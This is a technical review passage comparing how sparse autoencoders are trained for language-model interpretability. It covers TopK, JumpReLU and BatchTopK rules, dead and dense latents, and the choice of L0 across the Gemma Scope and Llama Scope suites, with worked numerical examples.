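In the version of Gao and colleagues, the encoder and the loss are

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{TopK}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2.$$

The loss has no sparsity term, so it doesn't cause shrinkage by pulling latent values towards zero. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing which latents were active on each token and then searching for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs, the best values were on average higher than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. For TopK SAEs, the differences were smaller and had no consistent direction. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, so TopK's advantage doesn't come only from avoiding shrinkage.

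TopK is closely related to JumpReLU. Keeping the K largest latents on a token is the same as applying a threshold between the K-th and the next largest value. All latents share this threshold, which changes from token to token, whereas in JumpReLU each latent has its own threshold that stays the same on every token.

The main weakness of TopK is that a latent outside the K largest outputs zero and gets no gradient from that token. A latent that is outside the top K on every token never trains, so it will probably stay outside. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents ended up dead in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, an early language model, when they did nothing to prevent it.

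They used two. One was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Gemma Scope also does. The other was an auxiliary loss, which works as follows. During training, the code flags a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for some number of tokens, typically 10 million. On each token it computes the error that the main reconstruction leaves, $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. It then takes the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, decodes them with the same decoder weights into a vector $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$, and adds a small penalty for missing the error:

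$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2.$$

The extra term gives the dead latents a gradient that pushes them towards reconstructing what the live latents miss. It adds about 10% to the compute, because the encoder pass has already been computed. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

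The Llama Scope team left out the auxiliary loss, saying that dead latents are rarely an issue in its SAEs. This is plausible because those SAEs have only 8 or 32 latents per activation dimension, while the GPT-2 SAE with 90% dead latents had about 2,700. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that the auxiliary loss improved fidelity only slightly for TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a method for training transcoders on many layers at once, still includes a version of the loss.

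### Ranking latents by what they contribute

Gao and colleagues rescale every decoder column to length 1 after each training step. The Llama Scope team lets the columns vary in length, which makes a latent's value alone a poor measure of its importance. A latent with value $f_i$ adds a vector of length $f_i\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$ to the reconstruction, so the team ranks latents by that product. It keeps the values of the K latents with the largest products and sets the other latents to zero.

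Suppose K = 2 and three latents have positive values on a token:

| Latent | Value | Decoder length | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

Ranking by value keeps A and C and drops B, the latent that contributes most. If the three directions are at right angles and the values are accurate, the squared error is 16. Ranking by product keeps B and C, which reduces the error to 9.

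Ranking by value would also be arbitrary when decoder columns can have any length. Doubling latent A's encoder weights and halving its decoder column moves it up the ranking without changing its contribution. The product of value and column length stays the same.

The Llama Scope team wanted to avoid a step that usually accompanies holding the columns at length 1: removing the part of each gradient that points along the column. The team conjectures that this step adds noise to the momentum (a running average of past gradients) in Adam, the optimiser that all these projects use. Gemma Scope does remove that part of the gradient, but its Adam settings switch momentum off, so this problem shouldn't arise there.

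In an ablation, the team trained the original version, with unit-length columns, and kept all other settings the same. It explained at least 0.05 less variance, and the team suspects bugs in its own replication. There are good reasons to share the suspicion:

- The two versions can represent exactly the same functions. Multiplying each latent's encoder weights and bias by its column length, and then shrinking the column to length 1, turns a Llama Scope SAE into an ordinary TopK SAE. The team does this to every SAE before release. So the gap can only come from optimisation.
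- Other groups saw small effects at most. Gao and colleagues found that holding the columns at length 1 slightly lowered the error, compared with leaving them free under the ordinary ranking. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no difference for JumpReLU.
- A loss of 0.05 is big. For an SAE that explains 80% of the variance, it raises the unexplained part by a quarter.

Even without a bug, the baseline used the modified version's learning rate, which may have been wrong for the baseline. The experiment is weak evidence that ranking by product improves reconstruction, but the simpler training loop may be reason enough to rank that way.

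### Lowering K during training

Llama Scope starts training with K = 4,096, the dimension of the activation, and lowers K to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, K = 4,096 turns on one latent in eight on each token. Starting at K = 50 would turn on only one in 655, and many latents would go a long time without any gradient.

The team tested annealing on the narrow residual-stream SAE at layer 15. With annealing, almost all latents fired at least once per million tokens throughout training. Without it, latents didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through. The annealed SAE also converged faster, but both runs ended at the same reconstruction error.

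So annealing saves compute without improving the final SAE, at least at this one layer and width. The saving matters if a team has to stop training before convergence, which is more likely with 256 runs on a university budget. Annealing could also explain why the team didn't need an auxiliary loss, since it lets most latents learn something before only 50 can be active at a time. But an auxiliary loss can revive latents that die later, and annealing can't.

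Gemma Scope's warm-up of $\lambda$ serves a similar purpose but takes at most 1% of a run, so Llama Scope spends a much larger share of its training on the transition.

### Replacing TopK with a threshold

After training, Llama Scope replaces the TopK rule with a single threshold, chosen so that K latents fire per token on average. The released SAE keeps every latent above that threshold. The example below has three tokens, four latents and K = 2.

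| | Latent values | TopK keeps | A threshold of 2.5 keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 9, 7, 5, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 5 |
| Token 2 | 6, 2, 1, 0 | 6, 2 | 6 |
| Token 3 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |

Both rules keep six values in total, so the average L0 is 2 for each. The threshold keeps one more latent for token 1 and one fewer for token 2 than TopK does. If the decoder directions are at right angles and the values are accurate, the squares of the discarded values sum to 28 under TopK and 7 under the threshold.

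The conversion has almost no effect in practice, although by this reasoning it should improve the SAE. Llama Scope evaluated all 32 of its narrow residual-stream SAEs before and after the conversion and found nearly identical L0 and reconstruction error.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests why. They trained SAEs with one K and changed the rule afterwards. Reconstruction got substantially worse when the test-time K was well above the training value, which they describe as a kind of overfitting to K. When K is 50, a latent that ranks 51st on a token never had to be useful there during training, so letting it through may not help much. They also replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, which did as well as TopK when it gave an L0 below the training value and worse when the L0 was above it. Llama Scope's conversion gives an L0 right around the training value, where the threshold starts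 to do worse.

Converting from TopK to a threshold makes it easier to tell when a latent fires, because whether it fires then depends only on its own value. Under TopK, a latent can be off on a token because 50 others were stronger, so a researcher has to consider all the others too.

However, L0 is no longer guaranteed. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length of the training sequences, L0 rose from 50 to 55.

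The released Llama Scope SAEs are therefore JumpReLU SAEs. Unlike Gemma Scope's, each has one threshold for all its latents, and training did not optimise that threshold directly.

### The training settings side by side

| Setting | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule during training | JumpReLU, one learned threshold per latent | TopK, K = 50 |
| Loss | squared error plus $\lambda$ times L0 | reconstruction error only |
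| Optimiser | Adam, $\beta_1 = 0$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Adam, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ |
| Learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine warm-up from a tenth of the final rate over 1,000 steps | warm-up from 0 over 10,000 steps; linear decay to 0 over the last 20% |
| Sparsity schedule | $\lambda$ rises from 0 over 10,000 steps | K falls from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% |
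| Input scaling | mean squared length 1 | mean length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ |
| Decoder at the start | He-uniform, columns of length 1 | He-uniform, columns of length 0.5 (32K) or 0.25 (128K) |
| Decoder during training | columns held at length 1 | column lengths free |
| Encoder at the start | transpose of the decoder | the same, except in transcoders |
| Biases at the start | zero | zero |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | bfloat16 (16-bit) |

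Llama Scope's learning rate is about 11 times Gemma Scope's, and the difference is larger relative to the size of the weights. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's scale. A decoder column of length 1 in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries with a typical size of 0.017, so one step changes an entry by about 0.4%. A column of length 0.5 in Llama Scope has 4,096 entries with a typical size of 0.008, so one step changes an entry by about 10%. Steps that large would keep an SAE's weights moving back and forth around a solution. This may be why Llama Scope reports that decaying the learning rate to zero helped significantly, while Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found that none consistently made their SAEs converge faster.

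Both teams use one learning rate for every width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that still converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents. If this holds here, the largest workable rate for Llama Scope's wide SAEs would be half that for its narrow ones, and the largest for Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs would be an eighth of that for its 16K ones. Neither team reports testing this.

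The odd-looking starting lengths in Llama Scope come from a formula, $\sqrt{2D/F}$, where $D$ is the dimension of the activation and $F$ the width. Suppose all the latents with positive pre-activations are on, which at the start is about half of them. With random directions of length $c$ and an encoder equal to the decoder's transpose, the reconstruction is then on average

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \frac{F}{2}\cdot\frac{c^2}{D}\,\mathbf{x},$$

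and this equals $\mathbf{x}$ when $c = \sqrt{2D/F}$. The match is rough in practice, because K = 4,096 lets through only some of the positive latents. By the same formula, Gemma Scope's unit-length columns start with a reconstruction about 2.3 times too long for a 16K SAE on the 9B model and 18 times too long for a 131K one. The early steps have to shrink it.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that less momentum gave slightly better JumpReLU SAEs, while Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning momentum for TopK. The Llama Scope team justifies using 16-bit numbers with a Gemma Scope test in which 16-bit and 32-bit activations gave similar performance. Neither momentum nor precision looks decisive. The learning rate and its schedule probably matter more, and they differ between the suites, as do the activation rule, the language models and the training text. Comparing Gemma Scope's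 published scores with Llama Scope's therefore can't isolate the effect of JumpReLU or TopK.

### JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained SAEs of all three types with 131K latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three sites after layers 9, 20 and 31, and at several sparsity levels. Each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, and the training curves showed that they had converged. The TopK SAEs were trained with the auxiliary loss.

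At a given L0, JumpReLU always had a lower delta loss than Gated SAEs. It was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. JumpReLU also takes less compute to train, because TopK needs a partial sort of the latents on every token. The difference is modest, since an approximate sort worked about as well as an exact one and was much faster.

They then tested whether the better reconstruction made the latents less interpretable. Five human raters judged latents from 81 SAEs without knowing each SAE's type. For each latent, a rater saw examples from its full range of activation strengths and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly responded to a single concept. The three types got similar ratings. With 405 ratings, or 135 per type, the margin of error on a share near one half is about 8 percentage points, and two types would have to differ by roughly 12 points for a study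 of this size to detect the difference.

The automated study was larger, with 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model read text on which a latent fired and wrote an explanation of the latent. The same model then used the explanation to predict the latent's value on each token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real values. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher on average than Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more within each type than between types. The scores have two limitations. Gemini Flash predicted values on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, this time without the true values, so an explanation could score well by describing those passages and still fail on new text. An SAE with random, untrained weights also scored clearly above zero, though much lower than the trained ones.

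Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider it unclear how well either measure tracks usefulness. Their study does support the conclusion that switching from TopK to JumpReLU slightly improves fidelity without a noticeable loss of interpretability.

The two papers that introduced these rules for language models each concluded in favour of their own rule, and a team may tune its own method harder than the ones it compares against. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 and found TopK best overall. ProLU is the same function as JumpReLU but uses a different substitute derivative to train the threshold. With ProLU's derivative the function did worse than TopK, and with the later one from Rajamanoharan and colleagues it matched or beat TopK. The way the threshold is trained therefore appears to matter at least as much as having one.

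### TopK against ReLU in Llama Scope

The Llama Scope team compared TopK only with the older ReLU design. On the residual stream after layers 7, 15 and 23, TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50 while matching or improving explained variance and delta loss.

Part of this threefold reduction may come from removing weak activations that a ReLU lets through, which could also be done after training. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a light penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold at test time sometimes worked better than training with a heavier penalty. A ReLU baseline treated this way would likely have come closer to 50. The team itself lists the removal of weak activations as one of two likely reasons for the improvement, along with reduced shrinkage.

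To compare interpretability, the team sampled 128 latents from each of three TopK and three ReLU SAEs, 768 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the 20 contexts that activated each latent most strongly, described the pattern and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two designs. In a manual check of a subset, about 10% of latents were uninterpretable.

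This test uses only the 20 strongest contexts, which contain no weak activations. The two designs should differ most there, because TopK removes weak activations. The team acknowledges this limitation. Gao and colleagues examined weaker activations using simple explanations made of word patterns, and TopK did better than ReLU. The explanations captured more than 1.5 times as large a share of a TopK latent's activations, with slightly lower precision. So TopK latents are probably easier to describe across their whole range, even if their strongest examples look the same.

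The two designs also learn similar directions. For each latent in the narrow TopK SAE at layer 15, Llama Scope found the closest decoder direction in the matching ReLU SAE. The similarities were far higher than those between two random SAEs of the same size. Changing the rule seems to have had more effect on when latents fire than on which directions the SAE learned.

### Testing on tasks with SAEBench

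None of these studies asked how well the SAEs work as tools. *SAEBench* (2025) is a benchmark built for that purpose, with eight groups of evaluations. Some are familiar, such as reconstruction with sparsity and automated explanations. Others involve a task:

- Sparse probing measures whether a handful of latents is enough to detect a labelled concept in text.
- Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both test whether switching off the latents for one concept changes a classifier's behaviour on that concept alone.
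- RAVEL tests whether an SAE separates different attributes of the same entity, such as a city's country and its language.
- An unlearning evaluation tries to remove specific knowledge from a model by editing latents.
- A feature absorption test looks for general latents that fail to fire in cases a more specific latent has taken over.

The developers trained the SAEs for their experiments with algorithms adapted from a shared open-source library. This helps with the tuning problem, since one team working in one codebase has less reason to favour any particular rule. The experiments also answer a request from Rajamanoharan and colleagues to compare SAE types on tasks like circuit analysis and model control. Doing a few per cent better on delta loss shows only that a rule reconstructs better, and Gao and colleagues point out how misleading that could be. An infinitely wide SAE with one active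 latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own latent, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

### BatchTopK, a rule between the two

Gao and colleagues listed the fixed number of latents per token as a likely weakness of TopK and wrote that one would ideally constrain only the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by pooling all the latent values for a batch of $n$ tokens and keeping the $n \times K$ largest. One token may get 80 latents and another only one, but the batch average is K.

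In the three-token example, BatchTopK keeps the six largest values during training, the same six that the threshold of 2.5 kept. The number of active latents can therefore vary between tokens from the start of training. Llama Scope allows this variation only after training, so its SAEs never learn to use it.

The two rules differ in the penalty $\lambda$ they effectively place on each active latent. Turning on an isolated latent of value 5 reduces squared error by 25. TopK turns that latent off on token 1, but on token 2 it turns on a latent that reduces squared error by only 4. The effective $\lambda$ is therefore at least 25 on token 1 and at most 4 on token 2. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives this formally. TopK amounts to using a separate $\lambda$ for every token, and BatchTopK to using one $\lambda$ for the whole batch. A JumpReLU SAE has one $\lambda$ for the entire run.

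*AbsTopK* (2025) puts ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK into a common framework. Each rule exactly solves a small optimisation problem, which is to find the vector closest to the pre-activations under a sparsity penalty or limit. If the penalty is proportional to the latent values, the solution is a ReLU shifted by a constant, and the shift causes shrinkage. If the penalty is a fixed amount per active latent, the solution is JumpReLU. If there is no penalty but at most K latents can be active, the solution is TopK. In this framework, an SAE's encoder is a single step of a longer sparse-coding algorithm, which is why it only approximates the best set of latents.

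With BatchTopK, a latent's output on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Like the Llama Scope team, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set it to the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each batch.

"BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders" tested BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, with K at 16, 32 and 64. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and did less damage to next-token predictions. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures at every sparsity level on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every level, but JumpReLU had lower prediction loss at K = 32 and K = 64.

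Two details of the experiment may have favored BatchTopK. First, all the SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens, against 8 billion in the JumpReLU paper and at least 4 billion in Gemma Scope. One practitioner reported that JumpReLU thresholds hardly move in the first billion, so the JumpReLU baselines may not have converged. Second, the activation at the special token that opens every sequence carries little information. BatchTopK used very few latents there, which left more for other tokens, while TopK had to use K. Both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude that token from training, so this part of the advantage wouldn't carry over to them.

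Like TopK, BatchTopK needs an auxiliary loss, which doesn't always prevent dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* still found them in BatchTopK SAEs trained on synthetic data with an L0 of 15. These latents fired occasionally, but far too rarely to count as live under the usual test, which the paper takes as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

### What later suites chose

The two later suites for other model families, Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen3 suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, both use JumpReLU. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added Matryoshka training, which makes nested subsets of the latents reconstruct the input. The Qwen3 suite has SAEs at three places in each block.

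Gemma Scope 2, which also uses JumpReLU, comes from much the same team as the original, and the Qwen3 team took its reasons for choosing JumpReLU from Gemma Scope. Most of the case for JumpReLU over TopK in these suites therefore rests on one research group's experiments, which found only a small advantage.

Researchers who aren't releasing suites agree less on which rule to use. The 2025 paper *Sparse but Wrong* treats BatchTopK and JumpReLU as joint state of the art and experiments on both. *Cross-Layer TopK* extends the pooling idea to layers, choosing the K largest latents across all the layers of a transcoder, so some layers can use more latents than others.

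Being able to set the L0 in advance is also a much weaker reason to choose TopK than it once was. BatchTopK allows this without fixing the count on each token, and JumpReLU allows it with the target penalty used in Gemma Scope 2. For a new suite, the choice between BatchTopK and JumpReLU probably depends on which one the team can train reliably. JumpReLU needs a bandwidth and enough tokens for its thresholds to settle, while BatchTopK needs an auxiliary loss and a conversion step at the end.

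## How many latents fire, and how often

To set the number of latents active on a typical token, the Gemma Scope team tried several values of $\lambda$, the Llama Scope team fixed K at 50, and McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 toward a target L0.

### What each method gives a user

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the team sets | $\lambda$ | K | a target L0 |
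| Values | several per site and width | 50 | 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers of each model |
| L0 of the finished SAE | known only after training | about 50 | close to the target |
| Sparsity levels a user can choose from | about five | one | two or three |

In Gemma Scope, a researcher studying one layer can start with a very sparse SAE, which has few active latents to interpret, and check the findings against a denser SAE that reconstructs better. Comparing layers is harder because the same $\lambda$ can produce different L0s at different sites, so the researcher must use the SAEs with the closest L0s. Sweeping $\lambda$ also takes the team a lot of compute, because they can identify a bad choice only after the thresholds settle, which can take more than a billion tokens according to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*.

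*Llama Scope* uses the same L0 at both widths and at every layer, so differences in L0 can't explain why one of its SAEs reconstructs better than another. But a researcher who wants 20 or 200 active latents per token has to train a new SAE.

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs in three L0 ranges, kept roughly aligned across layers: "small" (10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "big" (90 to 150). The team recommends a medium SAE with 256K latents for most purposes, but these exist only at the four layers with the larger sweep.

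### The penalty that aims at a target

Write $\ell$ for the number of active latents and $L^*$ for the target. McDougall and colleagues replace the linear penalty $\lambda\ell$ with

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,(\ell - L^*)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $\ell$ is the price of one more active latent:

$$\frac{4\lambda\,(\ell - L^*)}{L^*}.$$

Each additional active latent adds $\lambda$ to the linear penalty. The amount it adds to the quadratic penalty depends on how far the SAE's L0 is from its target. With a target of 100, that amount is $4\lambda$ at an L0 of 200, $\lambda$ at 125 and zero at 100. At an L0 of 50 it is $-2\lambda$, so turning on another latent lowers the loss, and training lowers the thresholds. Training updates the thresholds with the same substitute gradients as before, using this amount in place of $\lambda$.

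With the printed factor of $2/L^*$, the penalty's gradient at twice the target is $4\lambda$, four times the linear penalty's, though McDougall and colleagues write that the two roughly match there. The gradients match at $1.25L^*$ instead. A factor of $1/(2L^*)$ would make them match exactly at $2L^*$, so the 2 may have ended up on the wrong side of the fraction. The error matters only to someone reimplementing the penalty from the paper.

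The quadratic penalty doesn't hit its target exactly, because at the target the price is zero and almost any latent would be worth turning on. Suppose a linear penalty with coefficient $\lambda_0$ would have produced an L0 of $L^*$ at some site. The quadratic penalty reaches that price at

$$\ell = L^*\left(1 + \frac{\lambda_0}{4\lambda}\right),$$

and the SAE settles at or a little below this point. If $\lambda$ equals $\lambda_0$, L0 ends up at most 25% too high. If $\lambda$ is ten times larger, the overshoot is at most 2.5%. So $\lambda$ no longer determines where L0 lands, only how tightly training holds it there, and one value can serve many sites.

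The formula leaves one question open. As printed, it applies to the count on a single token, and averaging a squared distance over tokens also penalises variation between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - L^*)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\ell] - L^*\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\ell).$$

Suppose the target is 50 and a batch has two tokens, one with 20 active latents and one with 80. The printed penalty is $36\lambda$ for each token, but it would be zero if it applied to the batch's average L0. The team chose JumpReLU partly because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, and a per-token penalty discourages that variation. McDougall and colleagues describe the aim as a specific *expected* sparsity, which suggests they use the batch average.

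### What the sparsity-fidelity curves leave out

Lieberum and colleagues plot delta loss against L0, and a better training recipe moves the curve towards the corner where both are low. This is a sensible way to compare recipes whose SAEs end up at different L0s, and most of the evidence for JumpReLU over other activation rules comes from such curves.

The curves don't show how activity is spread over the latents. An SAE in which the same 50 latents fire on every token and the others never fire has an L0 of 50, but it isn't sparse in any useful sense. An SAE in which 16,384 latents each fire on about 0.3% of tokens has the same L0.

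They also don't show whether people can understand the latents. In an early test described on Transformer Circuits, the site where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, replacing the L1 penalty with one based on a tanh function improved the trade-off between L0 and squared error but made the latents significantly less interpretable.

The more basic objection is that an SAE can reach a better point on the curve with worse directions. *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, demonstrates this on synthetic data, where the true features are known. The data has 50 features at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. The paper compares two SAEs limited to an L0 of 5. The one built with the correct feature directions had a squared error of 4.88. The other, trained in the ordinary way, learned directions that mixed several features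 but had an error of only 2.73, so a team choosing by the curve would reject the correct SAE.

### Is there a correct L0?

A small example shows why mixing features can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B each have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. Each appears alone on 10% of tokens, and both appear together on another 10%. An SAE has two latents and may use only one per token. If the latents match A and B exactly, the SAE reconstructs the single-feature tokens perfectly but misses one feature on the tokens that have both, so the average squared error is 0.1.

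Now tilt the second latent away from B and towards A by an angle $\varphi$. The error on the B-only tokens rises from 0 to $\sin^2\varphi$, while the error on the tokens with both features falls from 1 to $1 - \sin 2\varphi$. The average is

$$0.1\,\big(\sin^2\varphi + 1 - \sin 2\varphi\big),$$

which is lowest at about 32°, where it equals 0.038. The SAE removes more than 60% of its error by learning a latent that is mostly B and partly A. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a case of this kind, with two features and one active latent, to prove that the correct dictionary doesn't minimise the error when L0 is too low. It isn't even a local minimum, so gradient descent will leave it.

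They then tested this in a model with five features, two of them present on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, started at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, drifted away from it. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the first feature, with the same sign as the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

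The negative case is worrying for language models because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "not Harry Potter". Steering a model with such a latent would also push it in a direction that may not represent anything, and they suspect this helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results.

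An L0 that is too high also does damage, but less than one that is too low. In the model with 50 features, an L0 of 18 damaged some latents but left many correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. The damage from a low L0 is hard to undo. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the true features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 didn't fully recover them. Llama Scope lowers K to its final value during training, which is the safe direction.

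**How this carries over to real models.** Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a substitute for the correct L0. They reasoned that latents which mix the same features will point in similar directions, and measured the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\big|.$$

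On synthetic data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents were then trained at a range of L0s on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing scores on more than 100 tasks also peaked at an L0 of around 200.

The best evidence in the paper is that two very different measurements agree, one using only the decoder's geometry and the other using labelled text. Both suggest an L0 well above those in common use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso searched Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, and found that an L0 below 100 is very common even for large models. Llama Scope's L0 of 50 and every L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 are also below 200.

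There are several reasons not to treat 200 as the right number:

- The measure gives a clear warning at low L0 but a vague optimum. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B the curve is nearly flat over a long stretch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using it mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests.
- The answer depends on the activation rule. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.
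- It also depends on width. When they trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, because the SAE should represent only the most frequent features. If this holds for language models, Llama Scope's K = 50 can't be right for both 32K and 128K latents.
- The models are small and the training runs short. Each SAE in the sweeps at layers 5 and 7 trained on 500 million tokens, an eighth of the minimum in Gemma Scope.

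A language model may also have no single correct number of active features. In the synthetic data, every feature is either off or on at a substantial strength, so there is a definite number to recover. In a language model, feature strengths may well fall continuously towards zero, which would make any cut-off partly a matter of choice.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on synthetic data with Anthropic's method, L0 stayed close to 11 across a wide range of sparsity coefficients $\lambda$. We would expect this if all features are much stronger than the threshold, because raising the threshold a little would then turn none of them off. If the same plateau existed in language models, a sweep over $\lambda$ would be enough to find the correct L0. Lieberum and colleagues got SAEs with clearly different L0s by varying $\lambda$, which suggests that any plateau in Gemma 2 is weak,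 although they used a different version of the training method.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, the projections of the data onto the decoder columns suggested that some latents were cleaner than at 200, while others fired far too often. BatchTopK can't fix this because it gives all latents one threshold. JumpReLU can set a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why it did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high.

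McDougall and colleagues found that on Gemma 3 1B, SAEs with a higher L0 reconstructed better but scored about the same on automated interpretability. This fits poorly with the argument that an L0 of 10 mixes other features into nearly every latent, which one might expect to lower the scores. But automated scores mostly test whether an explanation predicts when a latent fires, and a small contribution from unrelated features might not affect that much. The L0 targets also stop at 150, so the comparison may not include any SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would call correct.

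The evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 distorts the latents looks fairly strong, but the evidence for choosing 200 over, for example, 100 looks weak. The Gemma 3 result also removes one argument for keeping L0 low, since a higher L0 didn't make latents harder to explain. The remaining argument is the extra work, because a researcher has four times as many latents to look at on each token at an L0 of 200 as at 50, and circuits have more parts.

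### Latents that almost never fire

A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. The frequencies of all the latents in an SAE add up to its L0, so the average frequency is L0 divided by the width. At a given L0, wider SAEs therefore have rarer latents. With an L0 of 50, the average is 0.15% for 32K latents and 0.04% for 128K. Individual frequencies vary widely around the average, and teams worry about both the latents that fire very often and those that fire very rarely.

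Some latents fire so rarely that they contribute nothing. The Llama Scope team counts a latent as inactive if it doesn't fire once in 100,000 tokens. The team considers it satisfactory if about 10% of latents are inactive, and expects more in wider SAEs.

This is a loose test for death. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of staying silent over 100,000 tokens, yet it might represent a rare concept perfectly well. Gao and colleagues waited 10 million tokens before they called a latent dead, so their 7% dead latents in a 16-million-latent SAE and Llama Scope's 10% inactive ones aren't comparable. The Llama Scope team says that its figure includes both ultra-rare features and training failures. (Attention outputs cause more trouble with dead latents than other sites.)

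### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense latents are at the other end, and by the usual definition they fire on more than 10% of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues measured how often latents fire over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for SAEs with 16K to 524K latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B. Most latents became rarer as the width grew, but a cluster of extremely frequent ones remained at every width. TopK SAEs also have such a cluster, but Gated SAEs don't.

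One possible reason is that an L0 penalty is the same for weak and strong activations, while the L1 penalty used to train Gated SAEs grows in proportion to strength. With $\lambda = 6\times10^{-4}$, a latent of strength 0.3 in normalised units incurs an L0 penalty of 0.0006 each time it fires. An L1 penalty with the same cut-off would be about 0.013, over 20 times as much. A strong latent that is nearly always on is therefore penalised far less under L0. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a developer guessed that switching back to L1 would remove the dense latents, but the team hadn't checked.

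Llama Scope's guideline is to keep dense latents, those that fire on over 10% of tokens, below 2% of the total. With K = 50, its SAEs always meet this guideline, because more than 500 dense latents would push L0 above 50. Five hundred latents are 1.5% of a 32K SAE and 0.4% of a 128K one. Even the narrower SAEs could exceed 2% only at an L0 above about 66, so meeting the guideline is not evidence that Llama Scope's training went well.

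Dense latents can account for most of an SAE's L0. In a 32K SAE with an L0 of 50, if 1% of the latents each fired on 15% of tokens, they would make up about 49 of the 50 latents active on an average token. L0 alone therefore doesn't show how many of the active latents represent something specific about the token.

### Removing them with a frequency penalty

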